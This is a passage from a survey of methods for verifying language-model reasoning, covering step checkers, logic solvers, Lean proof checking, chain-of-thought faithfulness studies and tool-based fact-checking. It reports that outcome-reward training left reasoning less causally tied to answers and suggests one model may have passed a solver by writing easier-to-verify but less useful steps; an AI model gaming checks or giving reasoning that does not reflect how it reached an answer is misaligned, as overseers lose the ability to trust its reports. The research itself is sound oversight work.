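On ClaimTrees, ARES still scored at least 89 with chains of 50 steps, while the other methods fell to between 30 and 40. On PRMBench, the whole-chain judge scored slightly higher than ARES, although the paper's text describes ARES as the best there. The gap was smaller than the variation between test splits, but the judge led more clearly, 67.5 to 63.6, with the small model Qwen3 4B.

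You et al. explain that errors in ordinary solutions spread less, and that the labels don't always show when they do spread. ClaimTrees contains the kind of error ARES was built to find, so the large gain there is good evidence that sampling the premises stops a checker from trusting conclusions built on an error, but we can't infer much from it about how often this will matter in practice. On DeltaBench, accepting all the earlier claims did almost as well as ARES.

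ARES also takes more compute to run. It reuses the result when the same step and premises recur, so it needed only 3% to 31% of the theoretical number of samples. Cutting the runs for a ten-step chain from 265 to 17 barely affected its results on ClaimTrees but lowered its PRMBench score from 64.0 to 59.5.

### From mathematics to open-ended argument

Checking steps against cited premises can support very long arguments in mathematics. *Danus* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that proves theorems by building a store of checked facts. The checker is a separate agent that sees only the new proof and the facts it cites. One theorem rests on 664 supporting facts, in chains up to 54 deep. For the union bound to keep the risk of any wrong fact below 5%, each fact's chance of being wrong would have to be less than about 1 in 13,000 on average. The checker accepted a few flawed proofs, which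 people caught in the final review.

In deductive reasoning, a checker can safely ignore unused claims, because adding a premise never makes a valid step invalid. But an added premise can undermine a step that is only probable. In an example from You and colleagues, Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches by the sidewalk at sunset. An entailment model might give 0.85 to the conclusion that she is going for an evening run. If an earlier sentence said that she was an actor filming an advertisement, the conclusion would become doubtful. A method that looks for the smallest set of supporting claims could leave that sentence out, because it doesn't support the conclusion. For the same reason, the method could leave out the fall in burglary in neighbouring towns, even if the chatbot had mentioned it.

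Doubt also builds up along a chain of probable steps. If each of ten steps has an entailment score of 0.85 and is supported only by the step before it, ARES gives the last step a score of about 0.20. A system that uses this score to find errors will flag a step that a careful reader might accept.

Everyday arguments also leave many premises unstated. Ling and colleagues' checker is allowed to use common knowledge, such as the number of days in November. *VeriCoT* (2025), which translates steps into logic, makes such premises explicit and finds that ungrounded steps are the most common failure. But a checker that supplies missing premises can make almost any step valid. "The lights cut burglary" follows if the checker adds "a fall in burglary after new lights go up must be due to the lights". The inference is then valid but the added premise is false, so the error will be missed unless someone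 checks that premise as a factual claim.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, combine both kinds of check in ReasonDiag, a tool that draws the links between steps. In their example, a model's output gives 1992 as the year the Hubble Space Telescope was launched and then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The fact-checker tests the date, and a logic program tests whether the subtraction follows. Such help seems needed, as four of the nine experienced users in a preliminary study said they could not trace premises to conclusions in a long piece of reasoning. However, ReasonDiag uses PARC's method of finding premises, and the paper cites that method's 90% recall, which Mukherjee and colleagues measured only on mathematics.

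Several other recent papers state the limits of their checks. *VeryTrace* (2026) recalculates arithmetic but asks a language model to judge deductions and assumptions. *ARBOR* (2026), which tracks the state of a solution after every step, excludes open-ended reasoning and even mathematical proof. *Grading the Graders* (2026) argues that complete verification is possible only for properties that have a formal definition, which rules out diagnosis and legal analysis as a whole. A checker can still be useful in those fields, but its verdict depends on someone's judgement of how strong an inference has to be. *ARCHE* (2025) has three models vote on such judgements, and their joint verdict agreed with people more often than any single model's.

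### Whether the written steps produce the answer

All these methods judge the text as an argument. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explicitly treats its graph of steps as part of the output, not as a record of the model's hidden process. This is enough for a reader who wants to know whether to believe the answer, because a sound argument from true premises supports its conclusion however the model arrived at it. A reader who wants to know how the model makes decisions also needs evidence that the answer depends on the written steps.

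Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether a model's stated steps affect its answer, using puzzles in which the model looks up a chain of made-up facts. They reran each puzzle with one fact changed, so that one step named a different item. They then copied the model's internal activity at that step into the original run and checked whether the final answer switched to the one the changed step implied. In Qwen3 4B, the answer switched for 76.9% of the steps, compared with 11.3% when they copied the activity to a random position.

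In the usual, simpler test, a researcher edits the text of a step and lets the model continue. On the same puzzles, these edits changed the answer as predicted 88.2% of the time, so this test probably overstates how much the original answer depended on the step. In the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the internal test gave 68% for two-step puzzles but only 30% for six-step ones. Both models are small and the puzzles require looking things up in order, so these figures may not apply to larger models or to ordinary arguments.

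*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also finds that the difficulty of the task affects whether the written reasoning constrains the answer. The experiment corrupts one step, cuts off the rest and makes the model continue. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how likely the final answer was after each step. Models often settled on an answer suddenly, well before they stopped reasoning, and the later steps didn't change its probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. An error in a later step is still an error in the argument, but it doesn't explain the answer.

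A reader can't easily tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines a solution in which the model twice wonders whether it has made a mistake. The two remarks look similar, but only one had a large effect, raising the probability of the final answer by 0.42. Steps with such large effects were rare.

Training can weaken the link between reasoning and answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for correct final answers. They measured *causal importance* by cutting the reasoning off at each point and comparing the probability of the final answer with its probability after the full reasoning. They also measured *sufficiency*, or whether another model gives the same answer when it sees only the reasoning as when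 it also sees the question. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17.

On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. The reasoning model seems to have learned to solve those puzzles without using what it wrote. Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both measures. One was to train the model beforehand on a small number of good worked solutions. The other was to add the measures to the reward, which kept the gain in accuracy.

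## Translating steps into logic and formal proof

A language model that scores entailment may give different verdicts on the same inference, or accept a bad one because it reads well. Solvers and proof checkers apply fixed rules instead. But they only work on formulas, so something, usually another language model, has to translate each step first. Many of the mistakes described below come from that translation.

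A *constraint solver* takes a list of formulas and looks for values that make all of them true. To test whether a step follows, a program gives the solver the premises and the opposite of the conclusion. In the burglary example, no values satisfy "200 burglaries in 2023", "150 in 2024" and "the fall was not 25%", so the 25% follows. The solver can find values that make the fall and the installation true but "the lights cut burglary" false, so that claim doesn't follow. The premises also need to be checked on their own, because if they contradict each other, no values satisfy them and every conclusion passes the test.

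A *proof checker* such as Lean takes a statement and a complete proof, and checks every inference in the proof. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, so the proof can come from any source, including a language model. A rejected proof doesn't show that the statement is false, because another proof might succeed.

### Charlie's benefits claim

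*VeriCoT* translates steps into *first-order logic*, a formal language for objects, their properties and their relations, with equivalents of "every" and "some". In its worked example, a user asks whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The model's first step, that Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, becomes:

birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)

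The symbol ∧ means "and". The translating model reuses names from earlier steps where possible and defines new ones, such as "age", only when needed. If several attempts fail, it marks the step as untranslatable.

The solver then tests whether the step follows from the claims VeriCoT has already accepted. If the step neither follows from those claims nor contradicts them, a language model proposes premises that might make it follow. VeriCoT translates these premises too, drops any that conflict with the accepted claims, and runs the solver again.

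| Step in the model's reasoning | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | The same facts | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth | Common sense |
| A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | The benefits document |
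| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None needed | |

Given the common-sense premise, the second step only requires subtracting 2005 from 2023, which gives 18. The third step follows even though its wording differs from the document's, because everyone aged 18 or under is also under 21.

If the model had written "at most 15" in the second step, the solver, given the premise in the table, would find the step unsupported, not contradictory as the paper says. That premise sets only an upper limit of 18, and a 14-year-old satisfies both limits. To find a contradiction, the solver would also have to be given the premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023, which people assume without noticing.

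A false premise can make a bad step logically valid, so VeriCoT uses a language model to judge whether the source supports each premise taken from it and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. On tax law questions, 93.5% of the premises from sources and 83.9% of the common-sense premises passed this check.

### When a pass is rare but reliable

The main test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on three kinds of question. The last column below can be derived from the other three columns.

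| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers, passed chains | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule puzzles | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% |

The checker has high precision but low coverage, meaning it is usually right when it passes a chain but passes few. On 1,000 tax questions, about 152 chains would pass, and 132 of those would end in the right answer, so a pass is some reason to trust an answer. But about 668 of the 848 failing chains would also end in the right answer, so a failure is almost no reason to doubt one. On the biomedical questions, even a pass adds little, since 81.4% of the answers were right without any check.

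These figures count right answers, so they don't show how many of the passed chains were sound. Most passes also depend on the added premises. Without them, only 0.6% of the tax law chains and 3.3% of the rule puzzles passed.

VeriCoT can also return the problems it finds to the model. After one rewrite, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but answer accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so the rewrites mostly improved the justifications for answers the model had already given.

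### Checking steps as the model writes them

VeriCoT waits for a finished chain, by which time later steps may already depend on a bad one. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step before the model writes the next. The model has to state which facts a step uses, what background knowledge it assumes and what it concludes. The step's score is:

score = λ × (premise check) + (1 − λ) × (solver result)

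The premise check is 1 if the premises are consistent and come from the question or from acceptable common knowledge, and 0 otherwise. The solver result is 1 if the conclusion follows from the premises, 0 if the premises contradict the conclusion or the translation keeps failing, and a fraction α if the solver can't decide. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two parts.

Suppose λ and α are both 0.5 (invented values). "The lights cut burglary" would score 0.75, because its premises are fine and nothing refutes it. The step must also meet two thresholds, one for its own score and one for the average score so far. If it misses either, the model receives an explanation and rewrites the reasoning from that point.

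The team tested seven models on eight sets of questions. The share of steps that failed verification fell in 52 of the 56 combinations. Some of this improvement is expected, because LogicTrack selects steps with the same kind of check used to measure failures. Accuracy is the more independent measure, and it rose in 29 combinations, fell in 18 and stayed the same in nine.

Accuracy can fall even when a larger share of steps is verified. With LogicTrack, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on rule puzzles rose from 54% to 80%. On LogiQA, a set of exam-style logic questions, its accuracy fell from 62% to 55%, even though the share of unverified steps dropped from 46% to 16%. Perhaps the model passed the solver's checks by writing steps that were easier to verify but less useful.

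On tax law, the premise check alone raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 60% to 71%, while the share of unverified steps rose slightly. The solver alone raised accuracy to 73%, and using both raised it no further, though more steps passed. Requiring a model to identify where its premises come from seems to help even if nobody tests the logic.

### Errors in human-written reasoning

Researchers often judge a model's reasoning against reasoning written by people, which can also be wrong. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, ran a solver on P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in which people wrote out their steps and cited the premises for each. The problems come with formulas for the premises and the final conclusion. Of the 763 problems with a definite answer and readable formulas, 354 had premises that didn't support the dataset's answer. Ansari and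 Liza set these aside, along with a few that needed a bracket repaired.

Only 202 of the remaining 386 chains passed every check. The solver tested 1,305 steps and rejected 230, most of them because of missing citations. When it could use all the original premises, 191 of the 230 claims followed. For example, one writer concluded that a German politician had sat in two parliaments, but cited the premise about the parliaments without the one saying that he was a German politician.

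Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 steps by hand. They attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation and seven to the dataset's own formulas. In one of the human errors, the premise was that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it is neither, but one of the two could still be true.

The solver found a human mistake in fewer than 2% of the steps it tested, and nearly half of the 39 hardest cases were not the writer's fault. A model that disagrees with a human-written reference may be right. An automatic rejection also doesn't prove that the step itself is wrong, because the problem may instead lie in its citations, the translation or the dataset.

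### Checking steps in Lean

Solvers handle rule puzzles and simple arithmetic well, but mathematics often needs a proof. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025; unrelated to the web-searching system SAFE) turns each step of a solution into a small theorem in Lean. For example, if a step rearranges an inequality, the old inequality becomes the premise and the new one becomes the goal. A model trained to write Lean proofs then tries up to 16 times to prove the theorem.

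The prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 such statements, and on 72.3% of those in geometry. A statement may go unproved because the step is wrong, the translation is wrong, or the prover ran out of attempts. Safe therefore labels each step as proved, not proved, not translatable, or having nothing to check, rather than rejecting steps that aren't proved. A tiny neural network then scores the whole solution from the sequence of labels alone.

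Llama 3.1, a small open model, solved 49.1% of a set of competition problems with one attempt each. When the network chose among five attempts, it solved 55.1%. A conventional model trained to score steps reached 58.1%, and combining the two gave 60.0%. The sequence of outcomes evidently carries a little information that the conventional scorer misses.

In *HERMES*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) try to make failed proof attempts easier to interpret. To check the translation, a language model first turns the Lean statement back into ordinary language and compares the result with the original step. If the two match, a prover searches for a proof of the statement and a proof of its opposite at the same time. A proof of the opposite shows that the formal statement is false, while finding neither proof leaves the question open. The model solving the problem receives the result and can change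 its approach.

This *back-translation* test misses many mistakes. In a sample of steps that had reached the prover, human reviewers judged 86% of the translations faithful on the MATH problems and 80% on the harder AIME competition problems. When a formula is slightly wrong, a model may describe the more likely version instead of what is written.

Translation also limited how many problems could be solved. On HARDMath2, a collection of difficult applied problems, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 16.6% when HERMES made one attempt at each translation and four at each proof. Raising proof attempts to 16 did not change the score, but making four attempts at each translation raised it to 30.3%. Success also depends on the subject. Lean's standard library has more than 56,000 entries for algebra but only about 5,800 for geometry, and many of the statements the prover could neither prove nor disprove were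 about geometry.

### Student proofs

Students' proofs are a harder test, because students write loosely and make real mistakes. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a tool that checks proofs in an advanced undergraduate linear algebra course. It translates a student's proof into Lean one step at a time, then explains the result in ordinary language. Experts reviewed all 137 proofs from 23 study sessions and found 1,038 correct steps, 117 wrong ones and four too ambiguous to judge.

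The translation changed the meaning of 2% of the correct steps (18) and 19% of the wrong ones (22). The most common reason was a small slip by the student, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible sizes. Lean can't process a statement like that, so the translating model tried again until the statement worked, and in doing so corrected the student's error, even though it had been instructed to preserve mistakes.

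When the translation was faithful, LeanSide rejected 40 of 1,020 correct steps, or about 4%. Some of these steps followed an unusual strategy that its library of course-specific lemmas didn't cover. Others left out details that a person would take for granted, such as the size of a matrix. These small error rates added up over whole proofs, and LeanSide reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs. It accepted only one faithfully translated wrong step, because it classified the step as repeating a known fact and doesn't check such steps.

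The table lists the step-level results, but their samples differ too much to rank them. For example, P-FOLIO's translation figure covers only steps that had already passed the solver.

| Test | Translations judged faithful | Verdicts on steps |
|---|---|---|
| P-FOLIO audit | 92% of 50 passed steps | 82% followed from their cited premises |
| HERMES | 86% (MATH), 80% (AIME) | Proof found for 87% (MATH), 76% (AIME) |
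| LeanSide, correct steps | 98% | 96% of faithfully translated steps accepted |
| LeanSide, wrong steps | 81% | All but one of the faithfully translated steps rejected |

### The mathematics of 2026

Research mathematics provides the strongest case for mechanical checking. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, far more than referees could read in a reasonable time. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count another 14 that needed repairs, which they call normal for new mathematics.

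Lean can also check proofs that no person could read. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena post describes compiling it successfully on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. Lean's kernel is a possible weak point and has had at least one bug that affected soundness. But de Moura, who created the language, notes in *Lean* (2026) that other programs can check exported proofs independently, so a proof need not depend on a single kernel.

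A compiled proof still establishes only the statement written in Lean. The Xena post illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

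A formal statement can also be true without matching the paper's main claim. In about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

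Comparing two statements is usually quick for an expert, but some statements depend on long definitions. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but expect lasting damage if people do it badly.

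### Whether the formula matches the sentence

An expert can compare a research paper's one main theorem with its Lean version, but nobody will do this for the dozens of steps that a chatbot's reasoning may contain. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests translators automatically by altering valid steps so that they become false. A faithful translator should turn the original step into a provable statement and the altered step into a false one. It makes a *silent correction* if the altered step comes out provable, and the fault is called *error induction* if the original comes out false.

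Eight translators were tested on 12,784 steps and their altered versions. All four models trained specifically to write Lean silently corrected many invalid steps, and those that translated valid steps better did so more often. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 made far fewer of these corrections, probably because specialised translators learn mostly from true mathematics and so tend to produce provable statements.

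Some of these corrections are hard to spot. One valid step relied on the equation 3ˣ = 5 and contained the number 45, which the test changed to 51. A translator called Kimina treated *x* as a real number in the original step but declared it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premises became contradictory and the false conclusion followed from them. Lean would accept a proof of this translation even though the altered step is wrong.

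The test can miss other faults. A translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would pass, although its formulas would be unrelated to the steps. The true error rates may therefore be higher than the measured ones.

Another safeguard is to have a language model compare the formula with the original before anyone tries to prove it. In *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model solves a problem and the system then tries to prove in Lean that the answer is right. With a judge comparing the statements, the system certified answers to 19 of the 30 AIME problems for 2026, all of them correct. Without the judge, it certified 11, of which five were wrong. Lean had checked all 11 proofs correctly, but the proofs for those five answers were of statements that didn't match the problems. The test was small, and the certificates still depend on a language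 model to judge correctly whether the statements match.

People can do this comparison if they know what the step was supposed to mean. The students in LeanSide, who had written the steps themselves, saw each formula translated back into ordinary language. They agreed with the experts on 87% of the faithful translations and 83% of the unfaithful ones. But someone reading a chatbot's answer has to work out its meaning from the text, and may find an altered version just as plausible.

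A translation that weakens a conclusion is more dangerous than one that strengthens it. If the solver proves a stronger conclusion, the original also follows. Three of the four unfaithful translations in Ansari and Liza's sample strengthened the conclusion, though they could still cause errors later, as premises that claim too much. If a translator weakened "the lights cut burglary" to "burglary was lower in the year the lights went up", the solver would prove the weaker claim from the two counts and the installation date, and the answer's one bad inference would pass as logically verified.

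## Sending claims to calculators, code and search

A calculation, a lookup or a short program can settle many claims without a logic solver or proof checker. *Routing* means deciding which tool should check each claim. Most of the errors described below arise when a language model selects what to compute or search for, or when a model interprets the result. Few come from the calculators and databases themselves.

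The table follows one claim from the burglary answer, "burglaries fell by 25%", through the procedure.

| Stage | Correct handling | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the claim | Arithmetic on two counts | The system mistakes it for an opinion and skips it |
| Choose a tool | Calculator | A web search, which finds the national figure |
| Write the query or program | (200 − 150) ÷ 200 | The program uses the wrong quantity or year |
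| Run it | 0.25 | The program crashes, or a search finds nothing useful |
| Compare the output with the claim | 0.25 is 25% | A rounding difference looks like a mistake |

An error in the third stage is especially hard to notice. The drop of 50 is 25% of the 2023 count and 33% of the 2024 count, and a calculator does both divisions correctly. If the chatbot had claimed a 33% fall, a model might have turned this into "50 ÷ 150 = 0.33", and the program would have confirmed a false claim. The 33% is how much higher burglary was in 2023 than in 2024.

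A correct division can still use the wrong quantity. If the town's population shrank by 5% over the year, burglaries per resident fell by only about 21%, and a resident asking about safety may care more about that figure than about the fall in total burglaries. Choosing between the two requires judging what the question means.

### FacTool

*FacTool* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) is an early general design that covers four kinds of text. The kind of text determines both what counts as a claim and which tool checks it, so the system doesn't have to choose a tool for each claim. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 judged claims correctly, first with three worked examples but no tool, then with the tool.

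| Text | Claim | Tool | GPT-4 alone | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | A fact of up to 15 words | Google search | 80% | 84% |
| Code | The whole program | Test runs | 77% | 89% |
| Mathematics solutions | One calculation | Python | 93% | 98% |
| Literature reviews | A reference's title, authors and year | Google Scholar | 45% | 98% |

The tool helped GPT-4 most when it checked references. ChatGPT had written the reviews, and only 33 of its 186 references were correct. Without a tool, GPT-4 accepted many of the invented ones, and only 23% of the references it accepted were correct, compared with 100% when it used Google Scholar.

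The mathematics results show the same problem as the 33% example. Every calculation that FacTool accepted was correct, yet the published rates imply that it passed 65 of the 100 solutions and that 20 of those were wrong. In one problem, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs only 60% of that. ChatGPT multiplied the total number of glasses by $5, and FacTool accepted the multiplication. FacTool also made the opposite mistake, rejecting 60,444,034 ÷ 12 = 5,037,002.83 because the answer was rounded.

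FacTool has no known correct outputs to check a program against, so it has a model write three test inputs and three solutions of its own. It treats the most common output for each input as correct and checks the original program's output against it. This fails if the model's solutions share a bug, as they did in a task about converting numbers to binary. It can also fail if the tests are too narrow. For one task, every test input contained only lower-case letters.

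Even when a search returns the right evidence, the model can misread it. With ChatGPT in place of GPT-4, searching slightly lowered accuracy on factual questions to 74%, from 76% with the better of two prompts that used no tool. In one case, ChatGPT cited evidence that a man in San Francisco had created the modern fortune cookie, then rejected the claim that it was invented in the United States.

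### Choosing a tool

A chatbot answer may mix facts, sums and code, so a general checker has to choose which tools to use. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that picks the better of two answers. A language model first answers questions about each text, such as whether running code might help. The system then runs the tools those responses suggest, or uses an ordinary judge if none seems useful.

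Tools greatly improved accuracy on difficult programming problems, raising one judge's from 38% to 72%. Without tools, all the judges did worse than guessing, because they tended to choose GPT-4's faulty programs over correct ones. On long factual answers, a search tool raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt. But a more detailed prompt reached 78% without tools, and adding search then gained only two points. On hard arithmetic problems, the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every version with tools. On easy programming problems, tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points, perhaps because running code added errors to a task on which the models already made few.

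Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 of their system's mistakes and found that it had chosen the wrong tool in nine. For example, it sometimes checked the facts in two answers when it should have preferred the one that refused an unsafe request. In 18 cases, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes NSVIF, a system that checks whether a text follows its instructions. It sends countable requirements, such as a word limit, to a program, and requirements such as a positive tone to a language model. GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 69 when it judged each text as a whole. Splitting the instructions into separate requirements and combining the verdicts with a solver raised this by 15 points to 84, and sending the countable requirements to code raised it by another 11 to 95.

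Routing lowered the F1 of a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, from 67 to 37, largely because the model misclassified at least one requirement in 508 of 820 cases. For example, it might test whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

When NSVIF used GPT-4.1, it wrongly passed 23 texts. Each time, the model had altered the text while copying it into the checking program, which then correctly approved the altered version. Ordinary software could copy the text unchanged, so this error should be avoidable.

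Training can improve tool use. In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to check answers to mathematics and science questions against reference answers, using Python where necessary. Further training, which gave extra reward for correct verdicts reached with a tool, raised the accuracy of verdicts that used a tool from 76% to 90%. This task is easier than checking a chatbot's claim, because the reference answer already shows which quantity is wanted.

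### Financial figures and the right formula

FacTool takes each calculation from the answer it is checking, so it repeats any wrong choice of formula. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) takes the formula from elsewhere. It checks numerical answers about company accounts using XBRL, a format that labels each figure in a filing with its meaning, period and unit.

A language model proposes which figures and which formula the question requires. VeriFin then takes the figures from the labelled filing, and accepts the formula only if it appears in one of four places:

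- the question itself;
- the filing's own calculation rules;
- a registry of standard definitions;
- a definition in the filing's text.

VeriFin abstains if it can't find a figure or establish a formula. Otherwise, a solver checks whether the answer matches, allowing for rounding. To check a figure for Apple's operating expenses in 2025, for example, the solver adds $34,550 million for research and development to $27,601 million for selling and administration, which gives $62,151 million. The same approach would catch the 33% error in the burglary example, because it would divide by the starting value, as the standard definition of a percentage fall requires, even if the chatbot didn't.

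Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on six models' answers to three collections of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong. On a collection of 600 questions answered by Qwen3-30B, VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers, while a language-model judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones.

The advantage is smaller with a stronger model. GPT-5.5 answered 597 of the same 600 questions correctly. VeriFin caught all three errors but also rejected 37 correct answers, so accepting every answer would have produced fewer mistakes. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong figure is than a needless review. On another collection, the judge accepted 31 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers. VeriFin accepted none but left a fifth of the questions undecided.

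The tests also favour VeriFin somewhat. The 600 questions came from the same kind of calculation rules that it uses, and 19 of the 59 definitions in its registry were specific to another of the three collections. Some of the perfect scores are based on little evidence. When VeriFin accepted only ten answers, all of them correct, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its precision was 69%.

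Choosing the right quantity remains difficult even with an authoritative formula. VeriFin checked one correct answer about 2025 against figures for 2026. In another case, it used the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value and so subtracted depreciation a second time.

### Claims about programs

A test run shows what a program does with one input, but many questions about code concern every possible input. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses program analysis, which tracks how values move through the code. A language model first answers a question about a program and explains its answer. Another step turns the response into formal facts, such as "the value set on line 1 reaches line 4". A logic program then tests whether the facts imply the property in question.

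One test concerned bugs in which a program uses a variable before giving it a value. The analysis confirmed an explanation only if the facts showed that a variable had no value at one point, passed from there to another point, and was used there. People judged 88 of the model's 100 explanations valid. The analysis confirmed only 18 of these, mostly because the model left out facts when translating its explanations. Repeating the translation five times and combining the results raised the number to 36, covering 13 of the 20 bugs. The analysis confirmed none of the invalid explanations.

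In the other test, the model had to classify pairs of code snippets as equivalent or different. It was wrong about eight of 20 pairs, and the analysis caught six of these mistakes. In one, the model's answer relied on the functions `has_value` and `IsEmpty` being exact opposites. The analysis treats functions with different names as different unless specified otherwise, so it rejected the answer, and the two functions did behave differently. But the team had chosen 15 of the 20 pairs because the analysis could handle them. The analysis was right about all 15 and wrong about the other five, which were equivalent pairs that it classified as different.

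A complete check would show that the code implies the facts and that the facts imply the property. Sistla and colleagues test only the second step and leave the first to future work. If the model misreads the code but describes its misreading consistently, a false explanation can pass the analysis.

### When running the tool takes too long

Some scientific tools take minutes to run, so rerunning them to score thousands of steps is slow. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to score search and code steps without rerunning the tool. The score reflects whether the tool suits the problem, whether the request has the right units and settings, and whether the reasoning uses the result correctly.

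The training data contain 86,314 steps. A step counts as wrong if its code or search fails. Otherwise, a model continues from that step several times, and the step counts as right if enough of the attempts reach the correct answer. A language model also reviews the tool use. These labels can be wrong, since a model can recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one.

On steps from molecular biology that used tools, running the code gave much better verdicts but took far longer.

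| Method | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no tool | 51% | 0.7 seconds |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, running the code | 86% | 283 seconds |
| Sci-PRM | 76% | 0.8 seconds |

The paper's text gives 81% in one place for the version that runs the code. Sci-PRM provides much of the benefit in a fraction of the time, so it could be useful for a first pass. However, across all the subjects tested, its F1 was only 0.56 on steps that used tools and 0.83 on other steps. GPT-5 mini scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.83.

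It makes little sense to have the trained model predict the result of a search that takes a few seconds. Sci-PRM caught 88% of invented scientific references but accepted only 54% of real ones. FacTool, which looked each reference up, rejected all the wrong ones in its own test and accepted 91% of the correct ones. The two tests used different references, so these rates are not directly comparable.

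*FactReview* (2026) limits slow checks by sorting the claims in a research paper by the evidence they need and running the paper's code only for claims that nothing else can settle. The user approves the plan and its estimated cost, and the system checks the most important claims first.

### Tools and a model's own knowledge

Newer models can correctly judge many claims without a tool. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims about subjects such as history, medicine and common misconceptions. The model judged 92 correctly with no tools and 93 with web search. A version that could choose between web search, scholarly search and code, and could also answer "uncertain", got 87 right and two wrong, and left six undecided.

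Yang presents the six undecided cases as sensible caution, because five of them rested on web pages and similar sources. But the version with only web search also made just two mistakes, and it answered every question. In this test, adding more tools and the option to abstain did not improve accuracy. The test is too small and too easy to settle whether they help in general, and tools should help more with facts a model could not have learned in training, such as a town's latest burglary count.

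### Claims that no tool can settle

No calculator, program or search can directly test the claim that the lights cut burglary, because nobody can observe the same year without the lights. A program could compare the town with others, but someone would have to choose those towns and argue that the comparison is fair. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) extracts causal claims from answers and has a language model mark each one correct, incorrect or not verifiable, so the verdict is a model's judgement rather than a measurement.

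Three other kinds of claim have the same problem:

- **Motives.** If the chatbot said that the council installed the lights to win votes, a search could find speeches and minutes, but these record the reasons people gave.
- **Forecasts.** A program can extend a trend into next year, but nobody can compare the prediction with the result until the year is over.
- **Evaluations.** To say whether the lights were good value, a calculator could divide their cost by the number of burglaries prevented. That number depends on the unproved causal claim, and people may still disagree about how much preventing a burglary is worth.

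Most of the systems above avoid such claims. Hall and colleagues exclude questions that need only qualitative interpretation, and Findeis and colleagues mainly use cases on which experts agree. Sistla and colleagues require the user to define the property to test, because an open-ended question about code doesn't specify one.

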